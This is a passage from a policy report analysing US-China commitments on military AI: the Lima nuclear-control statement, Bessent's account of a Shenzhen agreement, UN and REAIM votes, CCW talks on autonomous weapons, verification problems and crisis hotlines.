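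A general AI law would struggle to pass Congress and would face court challenges. Lucero thinks that two 2024 Supreme Court cases, *Murthy v. Missouri* and *Moody v. NetChoice*, support the view that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. The Court decided *Murthy* on other grounds and sent *Moody* back to the lower courts, so neither case settles whether the government can make a company test its models. The government has much broader powers over national security, including military AI and, arguably, chip exports. This helps explain why American negotiators prefer to discuss specific security risks.

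In China, the limits are more political than legal. When Lucero wrote in 2024, the only binding national rules on AI came from the internet regulator and dealt mainly with content, such as whether a chatbot's answers followed the Communist Party's positions. The rules were vague, and the agencies and courts that applied them had limited authority. Party leaders also wanted to control international talks rather than leave them to technical experts. China's promises on AI would therefore depend on how its leaders saw relations with Washington at the time.

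Suppose the two governments promised that companies would test every frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Bessent could agree to this, but if an American company refused, the government would need a law or a national security power to compel it, and the company could sue. Beijing could compel its companies much more quickly. But its order might be vague, and if relations with Washington got worse, Chinese officials might stop enforcing it without American officials being able to tell easily.

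Even export controls, where Washington's powers are strong, have legal limits. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The November rule could therefore face a legal challenge.

An incident channel requires less of both governments, because each can staff a phone line and send a warning on its own authority. But Washington would still depend on companies' reports, and the Treasury Secretary cannot promise Beijing what a California agency will do with the reports that state law requires.

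Lucero recommends several narrow agreements instead of one broad treaty, more chances for regulators to meet their counterparts, and unofficial talks to work out how each country would carry out a promise. Bessent's agenda is narrow enough to suit this approach, though trade and finance officials would need regulators' help to implement it.

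## What both governments have accepted on military AI

The United States and China have both accepted several statements about military AI, most of them multilateral, but none legally limits a weapon. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents went further and affirmed a principle on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing. Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on a broader principle in Shenzhen two years later, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention military AI.

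### Texts accepted with other countries

The loosest commitment came from a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action, agreeing that armed forces should develop and use AI responsibly and in line with international law. The call is voluntary, does not name any system that armed forces should avoid, and assigns nobody to check compliance. It is separate from the US Political Declaration, which Washington presented at the same summit and China did not join.

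The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, so neither the United States nor China did. But such resolutions are recommendations, and a government gives up little by letting one pass. Earlier that year, the United States and China had backed each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI, but both covered only non-military uses.

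The 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons carry somewhat more weight because governments adopted them in 2019 under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The treaty's members had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, according to the article by Wang and Zhu that CSIS translated. Members decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could have blocked the principles.

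Under the principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Governments should also check whether a new weapon would be lawful and consider the risk of terrorists getting hold of it.

However, the principles are not treaty law, and they do not ban or define autonomous weapons. Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than control, because an officer who sends out a drone to choose its own targets could satisfy the principle on responsibility by accepting the blame afterwards. The convention's members did not address nuclear weapons because the convention deals with conventional arms.

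### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also said their countries should carefully consider the risks of military AI and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary echoed the American one, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

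This is the two governments' best-documented bilateral agreement on military AI. Each told its own public much the same thing, so neither can easily claim later that the other invented it. The operative wording is also fairly precise. It covers one decision about one kind of weapon, and it requires human control over that decision, not just human responsibility for the result.

The statement has no legal force. Neither government ratified anything or agreed to a way to check the other's compliance, and a later president could drop the principle without breaking a treaty. The principle covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that warns of an attack or suggests a response. The sentence on military AI in general is much vaguer. It calls for prudence, and neither government is likely to describe its own programme as imprudent.

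The principle was probably easier to accept than most nuclear commitments because neither government had much to lose. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to launch gives up control over the most important order he could give. The statement still had some value, because each side could worry that the other might automate its response to react faster. A public promise makes that a little less likely, although outsiders still cannot inspect either system.

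At the time of the Lima statement, Washington had spent months trying to overcome China's resistance to discussing nuclear arms. According to Asia Financial, official talks had briefly resumed but then stalled, and a senior American official had complained publicly about China's lack of response. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 for the United States, and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Lima statement did not limit these weapons, and it was unclear whether it would lead to further talks.

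Asia Financial also reports that the Geneva session on AI was not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions. This weakens AI Safety China's claim that the Geneva session led to the Lima statement. A connection is still possible, because Doshi has said that an understanding on AI and nuclear command was an American priority from the start, and the two governments had other chances to negotiate it.

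### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The agreement Bessent described on 20 November 2026 would go well beyond nuclear weapons. He gave three versions of it in one CNBC interview. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times.

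These versions would have different effects. Suppose a ship's gun detects an incoming missile and shoots it down before any sailor can react. The first version seems to forbid this, because nobody took part in the decision to fire. The second allows it unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. Suppose instead that a general orders an attack by a thousand drones, which choose all the targets themselves. The third version allows this, because a human launched the operation. The second might not, because the drones are acting autonomously in what is clearly a major action.

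Bessent's wording is also looser than the Lima statement in one way. Biden and Xi required human control over a decision, while Bessent spoke only of humans being involved. A person who watches a screen and could object may be involved without controlling much.

Bessent is nevertheless a good witness. He attended the meeting, according to UDN, and Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, so it was not an offhand answer. Rapid Response 47, a White House account on X, posted part of his statement the same day, which gives it some official backing. But the post only repeated the interview, and included neither a readout of the meeting nor Xi's own words on what he had agreed to.

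The lists of attendees give some reason for caution because neither includes a defence minister or a military officer. UDN names Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Greer, among others, on the American side. The Chinese officials included He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi, and the heads of the finance ministry and the economic planning commission. Presidents can agree on a principle without defence officials, but armed forces would have to turn it into orders, and someone would have to decide what counts as "major".

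Trump's own remarks were less specific. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi agreed it was good to have at least some minimum limits on AI. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (roughly, "Trump: I discussed AI with President Xi, and both agree some limits are good"). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The next day, at the White House, he spoke of "joint guardrails". Frudd (2026), *Bessent*, a reposted Epoch Times article, reports that the White House did not respond before publication to a request for more detail on the agreement.

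| Speaker and date | What the speaker said about AI | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, 19 November, in the Chinese account | The two countries should work together to keep it under human control | Not mentioned |
| Chinese Embassy in Washington, 19 November | The same | Not mentioned |
| Trump to NBC and Fox News, 19 November | Both leaders want some limits or moderate regulations | Not mentioned in the reported remarks |
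| Bessent to CNBC, 20 November | Both presidents want humans involved in military decisions | The main point |
| Trump at the White House, 20 November | The two leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" | Not mentioned in the reported remarks |

### What China put in writing

Xi's call to keep AI under human control takes up one sentence in Xinhua's Chinese text, directly after a passage on cooperation against drugs, illegal migration, and telephone and online fraud. None of the surrounding text concerns weapons or armed forces.

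The only agreement in Xinhua's text is the action plan for the relationship. The text ends with a statement that the presidents exchanged views on international and regional issues, but it doesn't list the issues. They could have included military AI, but many accounts of diplomatic meetings contain the same sentence, so it is not evidence that the presidents discussed the subject.

Chinese officials had been using the phrase about human control for months. Xi told Trump at the White House in September that the two countries should keep AI development "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. He also asked for regular contact between the two armed forces to prevent crises, though the report presents this as a separate subject from AI. In October, Wang Yi told American visitors that AI should remain under human control and benefit people,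 Xinhua reports. The Chinese Embassy in Washington repeated the phrase on 19 November, according to ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (roughly, "Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules").

The phrase was already standard in September, so its appearance in the Shenzhen account is not evidence of a new agreement. The embassy's statement does not confirm Bessent's claim either, because it came out a day before his interview.

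Wang Yi did not mention the agreement in his opening statement at a press conference on the evening of the summit. He said of Xi and Trump only that they had given new guidance on putting their "constructive" relationship into practice. His remarks on AI in that statement were about jobs, public services and APEC projects, according to HK01's *王毅總結記者會足本重溫 談中俄美歷史性會晤、六大成果* (2026) (roughly, "Wang Yi's closing press conference in full"). The omission counts only slightly against Bessent's claim, because Wang was there to present the results of the APEC meeting and spent very little time on any bilateral talks.

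The Chinese and American accounts don't contradict each other. Keeping all AI under human control would include military AI, so a Chinese official could honestly accept Bessent's principle. But a general phrase leaves the armed forces more freedom than a statement that names them. Beijing may have preferred the general phrase for that reason, or Bessent may have read more into it than Xi intended.

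### The declaration with Russia

Later that afternoon, Trump and Xi met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three leaders issued a joint declaration. The declaration, published in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. The leaders called for reform of the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined fuel, and objected to what they consider abuses by the International Criminal Court. In the fourth point, they "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

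The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries all published versions of the declaration. They differed mainly in the order in which they named the leaders and countries, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. So Washington and Beijing were able to publish matching texts on nuclear war on the day of the reported agreement on military AI. The sentence on nuclear war was easy to agree on, since Ronald Reagan used it in 1984 and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it together in 1985.

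A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted naturally beside it. It may have been left out because Russia would have had to accept it, because the three governments finished the text before the presidents discussed AI, or because nobody proposed it. The omission therefore doesn't show that Bessent was wrong, or that Trump or Xi has abandoned the Lima principle. But nobody can cite the declaration as written support for what Bessent said or for the Lima principle.

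The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still take up AI. The leaders gave no date for it, although Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in touch at the working level. Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

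### How much weight the Shenzhen agreement can bear

Most likely, Trump and Xi both said, in some form, that humans should stay in charge of AI, and Bessent reported this as an agreement about military decisions. He was present and repeated the point, so he is unlikely to have invented it. But the presidents met for about an hour and discussed Taiwan, trade, drugs and much else, and by Trump's account they did not define the limits they wanted. They are much less likely to have settled whether humans should control all military decisions or only major ones.

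Alternatively, the two governments may have agreed on more than Beijing wanted to publish. Chinese leaders may not want to announce a rule for their armed forces in a summary of a meeting with an American president, especially before the two sides have worked out what it means. A Chinese statement that mentioned military decisions would be strong evidence for this explanation, as would a joint text from the AI dialogue or the nuclear talks.

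A broadly worded agreement would still leave both armed forces free to expand their use of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He supports the principle but thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Neither project would by itself violate any of Bessent's versions.

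Bessent's announcement does not change American law either. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills intended to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had passed neither bill when Bessent spoke. Without a law or a new order from the Pentagon, the agreement places no new legal duty on an American commander.

### Wang and Zhu's forecast

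In January 2024, Wang and Zhu predicted that the leading AI powers were "unlikely to reach a consensus on related arms control issues in the short term". Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement less than eleven months later. The statement proves the forecast wrong only if it counts as arms control.

The forecast failed by Wang and Zhu's own use of "arms control". "Related" refers to the earlier part of the sentence, where they discuss AI's involvement in strategic decisions and in carrying them out. Their example is the US Political Declaration, from which Washington deleted a passage on human control of nuclear launches. They say it did so because several obstacles, including the difficulty of inspections, made it too hard to promote "related arms control discussions". So they use "arms control" broadly enough to include a principle about who decides to launch. The two leading AI powers agreed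 on almost exactly that principle within the year.

Arms control usually means limits on weapons, often with a way to check that each side keeps to them. Biden and Xi agreed to neither in Lima. They also avoided the problem of writing one rule for nuclear and non-nuclear states, since both their countries have nuclear weapons. They were able to agree partly because they left out what Wang and Zhu had said would be hard.

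On that usual meaning, the forecast has held for much longer than the short term. Almost three years after the article, Washington and Beijing have not agreed to any limit on military uses of AI that either could verify. Nuclear arms control has weakened. New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. China still rejects three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and the leaders announced no such talks in Shenzhen. According to UDN, Trump said after the summit that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say it would give up half of them.

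Bessent's account of Shenzhen adds little to either side of the argument. Even if Beijing confirmed it, the two governments would only have another principle without limits or checks. But that principle would be much broader than Lima's, which would make it harder to argue that they can agree only on the most extreme case.

Wang and Zhu were right that verified limits are difficult, but wrong to treat a statement of principle as nearly as difficult. The deleted passage was their main evidence that military AI offers little room for agreement, so this error affects their ranking of topics.

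They also misjudged which military topics the governments would agree on first. They thought the governments might be more open about their positions on military AI and communicate about crises. Instead, the presidents agreed on the nuclear principle in 2024, while the governments were still promising to speed up work on military crisis communications in September 2026. The principle was easier to agree on because a president can affirm human control without revealing how his forces use AI.

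## Where agreement on military AI ends

The United States and China have each refused texts on military AI that the other accepted, and in February 2026 both refused the same text. A government's refusals are often more informative than its acceptances, because many of the texts it accepts don't require it to give anything up.

### Texts that one or both refused

China did not join the US Political Declaration of 2023. Governments that join say they will review new weapons for legality, test AI systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Little of this conflicts with what Chinese officials say about military AI, so China more likely objected to Washington writing the text and promoting it outside the UN.

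In the revision, Washington cut a passage asking states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Wang and Zhu took the cut as a sign that the subject was too hard. But the United States had made the same promise jointly with Britain and France in 2022, and did not withdraw it when it cut the passage. Washington may have cut it only so that non-nuclear countries could join without taking a position on nuclear weapons.

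The passage also covered software that the Lima statement leaves out, such as a system that warns a president of incoming missiles, because a warning helps inform the decision. Two months before Lima, a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action" that used the wider wording. The United States endorsed it and China did not. Beijing may have objected to the word "informing" or to something else in the text. Either way, Wang and Zhu have so far been right to be pessimistic about software that gives warnings and advice, though they were wrong about the launch decision.

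Washington was also less interested by the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported beforehand that the United States would not drive the discussions as it had at earlier summits. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Some weeks later, RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsements, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text. Neither the United States nor China had endorsed the principles by then.

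The A Coruña text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), accepts military AI and opens by saying that responsible use "can and should contribute to international peace and security". China sent an arms control official, Li Chijiang, who explained its concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. That concept is close to several of the principles China declined to sign. Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes such texts as unenforceable and mostly common sense, so neither government can have declined to sign because the obligations were heavy.

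The two governments' positions at the United Nations have nearly reversed. In November 2023, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with eight abstentions. The United States voted for it and China abstained, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Two years later, the United States voted against two resolutions that China did not oppose.

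One of these resolutions dealt with AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Russia, Britain and France joined the United States in voting no, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Three of those four had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of a launch, so their votes did not reject that principle. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which would include satellites and radio links as well as the launch decision. It also described this as a step to take until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and nuclear powers rarely like to see their current practices tied to that goal.

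The other resolution only arranged informal talks in Geneva about military AI. It passed 167 to 5, and the United States voted against it with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. A year earlier, only Russia and North Korea had opposed the Assembly's resolution on the subject, so the American position had changed under Trump.

Governments don't always explain why they reject a voluntary text, so the last column of the table gives the stated reason or, if there is none, the nearest official statement of policy.

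| Text or vote | United States | China | Reason, or nearest official statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join | China wants the UN to have the central role in making rules for AI |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | China calls the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons the best forum for the subject |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | As for the Political Declaration |
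| UN vote on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not against, but may have abstained | In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington rejected centralised global governance of AI |
| UN vote on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | For the United States, as above; China favours seeking common ground through dialogue |
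| A Coruña principles, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | For the United States, as above; China presented its own "human-centered" concept |
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Opposed | Not yet | The United States wants more work on how existing law applies; China wants a treaty "when the conditions are mature" |

China has been more comfortable with UN texts, while the United States, until 2025, preferred texts it had helped write. Since Trump's return, the United States has refused both kinds. The disagreement is therefore partly about who makes the rules. The two governments could avoid that question by negotiating alone, but they would still have to settle which weapons the rules should cover.

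### The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Washington and Beijing have gone into the most detail in the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment. This was progress, because governments had not agreed on a definition in the 11 guiding principles of 2019. The American delegate called the definition and the passages on human judgment particular advances, and China welcomed the report, according to the UN's automatic and unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

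The experts reached consensus partly by cutting the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, "including Russia and the United States", insisted on changes. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A month earlier, the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements on predictability and reliability "essential" for human control to be meaningful. Human Rights Watch does not name China among the states that weakened the text, but its list is not complete.

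The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty. The United States instead proposed a five-year plan for non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end. Seven countries, with Brazil and Austria among their public leaders, proposed to start negotiating rules, but any member could block the proposal. By September, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 70 of the 128 members as supporters of negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch.

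The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once, and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier. Beatrice Fihn, who founded a group that campaigns on international law, said the decision was "pushing the can down the road", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

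Fihn's criticism is fair as far as legal obligations go. But the experts' task has changed a little, from producing "elements" of an instrument to producing the instrument itself. Both the United States and China accepted the new task.

Reports on the conference, such as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), name the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, as the main opponents of binding rules. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". It gives no date and does not say what would count as mature. In September, China's delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which the United States could also support. China can therefore appear more supportive of a treaty than the United States while doing no more to bring one about.

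### Two definitions of too much autonomy

China might eventually accept a ban without giving up much, because of how it defines the weapons to be banned. In a working paper for the same talks in July 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five features:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. It works with no human intervention or control during the whole of its task.
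3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what humans expected.

The usual reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. No sensible general would order such a weapon, since it could attack his own troops and he could not recall it. Under the same paper, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend it at any time and its use complies with the laws of war. Most weapons that either country might actually build would fit the acceptable description or fall between the two.

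The American standard focuses on the person rather than the machine. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, but senior officials must approve some types before development and again before use, after checks on testing, training and legality. The directive does not define how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. A commander may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the area, hours and kind of target beforehand.

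Each standard has a gap that the other partly covers. China's criteria rule out a weapon that nobody can stop, but only if it is also indiscriminate and learns unpredictably. The American directive applies to ordinary weapons too, but a Chinese officer could not tell from it what American forces have ruled out. American diplomats have long preferred "judgment" to "control" because it allows this flexibility, though "human control" can be just as vague. The disarmament group Article 36 said during the talks that such terms are an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific rules to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

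The two governments do agree on some points of definition. Both want to keep the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons under discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. That word could leave out a system that only destroys equipment. The description that both accepted in September 2026 is much broader than China's unacceptable category. According to another automatic transcript from the UN, the experts' chairman said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on what its designers meant it for. China could accept a broad description because it only identifies the weapons to discuss. Several delegations had stressed earlier that a weapon could fit the description without being prohibited.

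### Five cases

The table applies the two national standards, the Lima statement, and Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen agreement to five situations. The results are this report's analysis, and neither government has ruled on any of the five.

| Case | China's 2022 criteria | US directive | Lima | Shenzhen, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches a nuclear weapon | Possibly not "unacceptable", if the system follows fixed rules and does not learn | Fails the standard | Forbidden | Forbidden |
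| A swarm picks its own targets after release | Allowed if operators can recall it | Allowed after review, if commanders exercised enough judgment beforehand | Not covered | Depends on the version |
| A ship's missile defence fires automatically | Allowed | Allowed, often without senior review | Not covered | Forbidden only by the strictest version |
| An officer approves a machine-made target list in seconds | Allowed | Unclear, because "appropriate" has no minimum time | Not covered | Allowed |
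| An AI agent carries out a cyberattack | Probably not covered, unless the attack can kill | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the version |

The United States and China clearly agree only on the nuclear case. China's 2022 criteria for unacceptable autonomous weapons would not cover a simple launch computer that follows a fixed rule, because it would lack at least the fifth feature, the ability to learn and evolve. This is a weakness in the criteria and doesn't indicate that Beijing wants such a computer. The Lima statement covers this case by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

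The swarm is harder to classify. Suppose a commander releases 50 drones over a strait with orders to attack any landing craft. According to the chairman's reading of the September text, the swarm is an autonomous weapon because the commander has named a class of targets and the drones choose among them. If the commander had instead chosen one particular formation of ships, the swarm would seem to fall outside the description. But the second case can turn into the first within an hour, as the formation breaks up and other vessels enter the area.

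The Red Cross wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a system given its instructions that morning may not detect the change. By the July draft, the experts' report no longer included this limit. Without it, the swarm's legality depends on how well the commander foresaw such changes.

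Automatic missile defence is less contentious than its autonomy might suggest. Navies have used automatic guns for decades because sailors cannot react fast enough to an incoming missile. The US directive exempts many supervised systems that defend ships and bases from senior review, and China's paper allows systems that their operators can switch off. Only Bessent's broadest wording would rule out these defences, which is a good reason to doubt that either president meant that wording literally.

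The target list may matter most, although none of the standards clearly forbids it. Suppose software sends an officer 180 possible targets in an hour. The officer has 20 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a label and glance at a picture but not to ask where the data came from. Because a person approves every strike, the software is not an autonomous weapon under China's criteria, the American definition or the September text. It also satisfies all three of Bessent's versions, since a human is involved throughout.

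Under the US directive's standard of appropriate judgment, a lawyer could argue that 20 seconds is too little time for an officer to approve a target in a city and enough at sea. But a rule that covers only the final approval would miss much of the problem, because the officer's judgment depends on how many targets arrive and how often the software has been wrong before.

Cyber operations are the most obvious gap. The US directive excludes autonomous cyber tools, the first of China's criteria is the ability to kill, and the treaty talks are about weapons that strike physical targets. Yet an AI agent that spreads through a rival's military network could blind radars or, if it reached missile-warning systems, make a government fear a nuclear attack. The Lima statement would not prevent this either, because a human would still make the launch decision, but would be relying on information the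 agent had corrupted.

### What the two armed forces are building

Both armed forces are moving towards the cases in the middle of the table. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026 would make the swarm a permanent part of the American forces. The Biden administration had already started the Replicator programme in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, which officials openly described as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. It had launched the Political Declaration six months earlier and saw no conflict between the two, since the declaration does not limit how many autonomous systems a country buys.

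Chinese policy also combines calls for restraint with preparation for AI warfare. In December 2021, China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, told the convention's previous review conference that great powers "should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". He also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. But China's 2019 defence white paper had said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the country's armed forces have been preparing for it. Li's wording still allows an army to seek an advantage well short of absolute superiority, so American officers could reasonably read his speech as only a criticism of the United States.

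Kitsch Liao described to VOA the Chinese military's interest in making decisions faster. That interest makes the target list more relevant than the swarm. Planners who want to act before their opponents do can keep a human in every decision but give that person less and less time. Liao also said there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. This makes it hard to say which decisions need more time.

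If Chinese commanders expect American software to produce a target list in five minutes, they have a reason to want their own in four, and American commanders face the same pressure. Both governments can respond to it without breaking a promise. A bilateral rule on the time or information an approving officer needs would address the problem more directly than another statement about human control, but it would limit the speed that both armed forces are paying for.

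### Why software limits are hard to check

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases up to 18 times a year to check whether the number of missiles matched what each side had declared. They could count missiles because a missile in a silo was likely to still be there the next day, and because a government could not hide many of them without building somewhere to put them.

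Nobody can check a limit on autonomy in this way, because two drones with the same wings, camera and warhead can differ only in a setting that makes one of them wait for a person's approval. An air force could leave that setting on during an inspection and turn it off that night with an update. France and the United States both told the September meeting that the experts had not settled how to review weapons after modification, so governments lack a common rule even for checking their own updates.

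Reading the weapon's code would expose its weaknesses. It also might not show how the weapon would behave, because a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its training data and on what its sensors detect in battle.

Even after an attack, outsiders often cannot establish what happened. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always reveal how far humans were involved in individual strikes. Experts quoted by the news agency DPA said in November that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, IBTimes UK reports, but activists told Texas Public Radio that drones able to strike independently had already been deployed in some conflict zones. While this is disputed, a government accused of breaking a promise not to use such weapons could easily deny it.

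Some of this difficulty results from choices governments make. A traceable weapon keeps records that investigators can use to reconstruct why it struck a particular target. An explainable one produces reasons that a person can follow. The requirements for traceability and explainability disappeared from the Geneva text in September. They would have committed each government to keeping the evidence that any later check would need, without opening American or Chinese weapons to foreign inspectors.

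In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to use such evidence. An armed force would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and publish only a short digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint would show whether the record had later been changed, without revealing anything about the weapon. If an attack led to a dispute, the government could open only that record to investigators.

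If the method were applied to the target list, the sealed record would show that the officer had 20 seconds and pressed a button, but not whether the officer had thought about the decision. A government could also feed false data into the record from the start, or refuse to open it. The method would work best if both governments wanted to prove that an incident was an accident, and worst for detecting a government that was cheating.

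### The record of the military hotlines

When governments can't inspect each other's weapons, they depend more on being able to ask each other what happened after an incident. The US and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but they have used it least during crises.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon said it had immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that Beijing had declined. China's defence ministry later confirmed the refusal and said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The line worked, but Chinese leaders chose not to use it to show their anger.

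Better equipment would not have helped, because the failure was not technical. Chinese analysts have often argued that crisis lines benefit the United States most, because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. On that view, keeping the Americans uncertain is useful. Chinese officers also need permission from political leaders before they can speak for their country, which takes time even if nobody wants a delay. AI could make both problems worse, because silence would deter as much as before but there would be less time to correct a mistake.

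Some contacts have gone better. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later after the two governments talked. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. He later told the Senate that the aim was to reduce tension. The drone case is encouraging because it involved an uncrewed machine and no casualties, and neither side had to make a decision within minutes. In the other case, Milley already knew the officer he called.

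Political disputes have interrupted even ordinary contact between the two militaries. High-level military communication broke off after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and Biden and Xi agreed to resume it only in November 2023. On 20 November 2024, four days after the two presidents agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had refused to meet Austin in Laos. American officials linked the refusal to arms sales to Taiwan.

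This record is a reason not to rely on a military hotline for an AI accident, but other kinds of warning may still work. A phone call works only if a senior officer picks up and says something, while a short written notice can be sent automatically to a duty desk, where the recipient can read it and act on it without appearing friendly. The sender still cannot be sure that anyone will believe it.

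### What a norm can do without inspection

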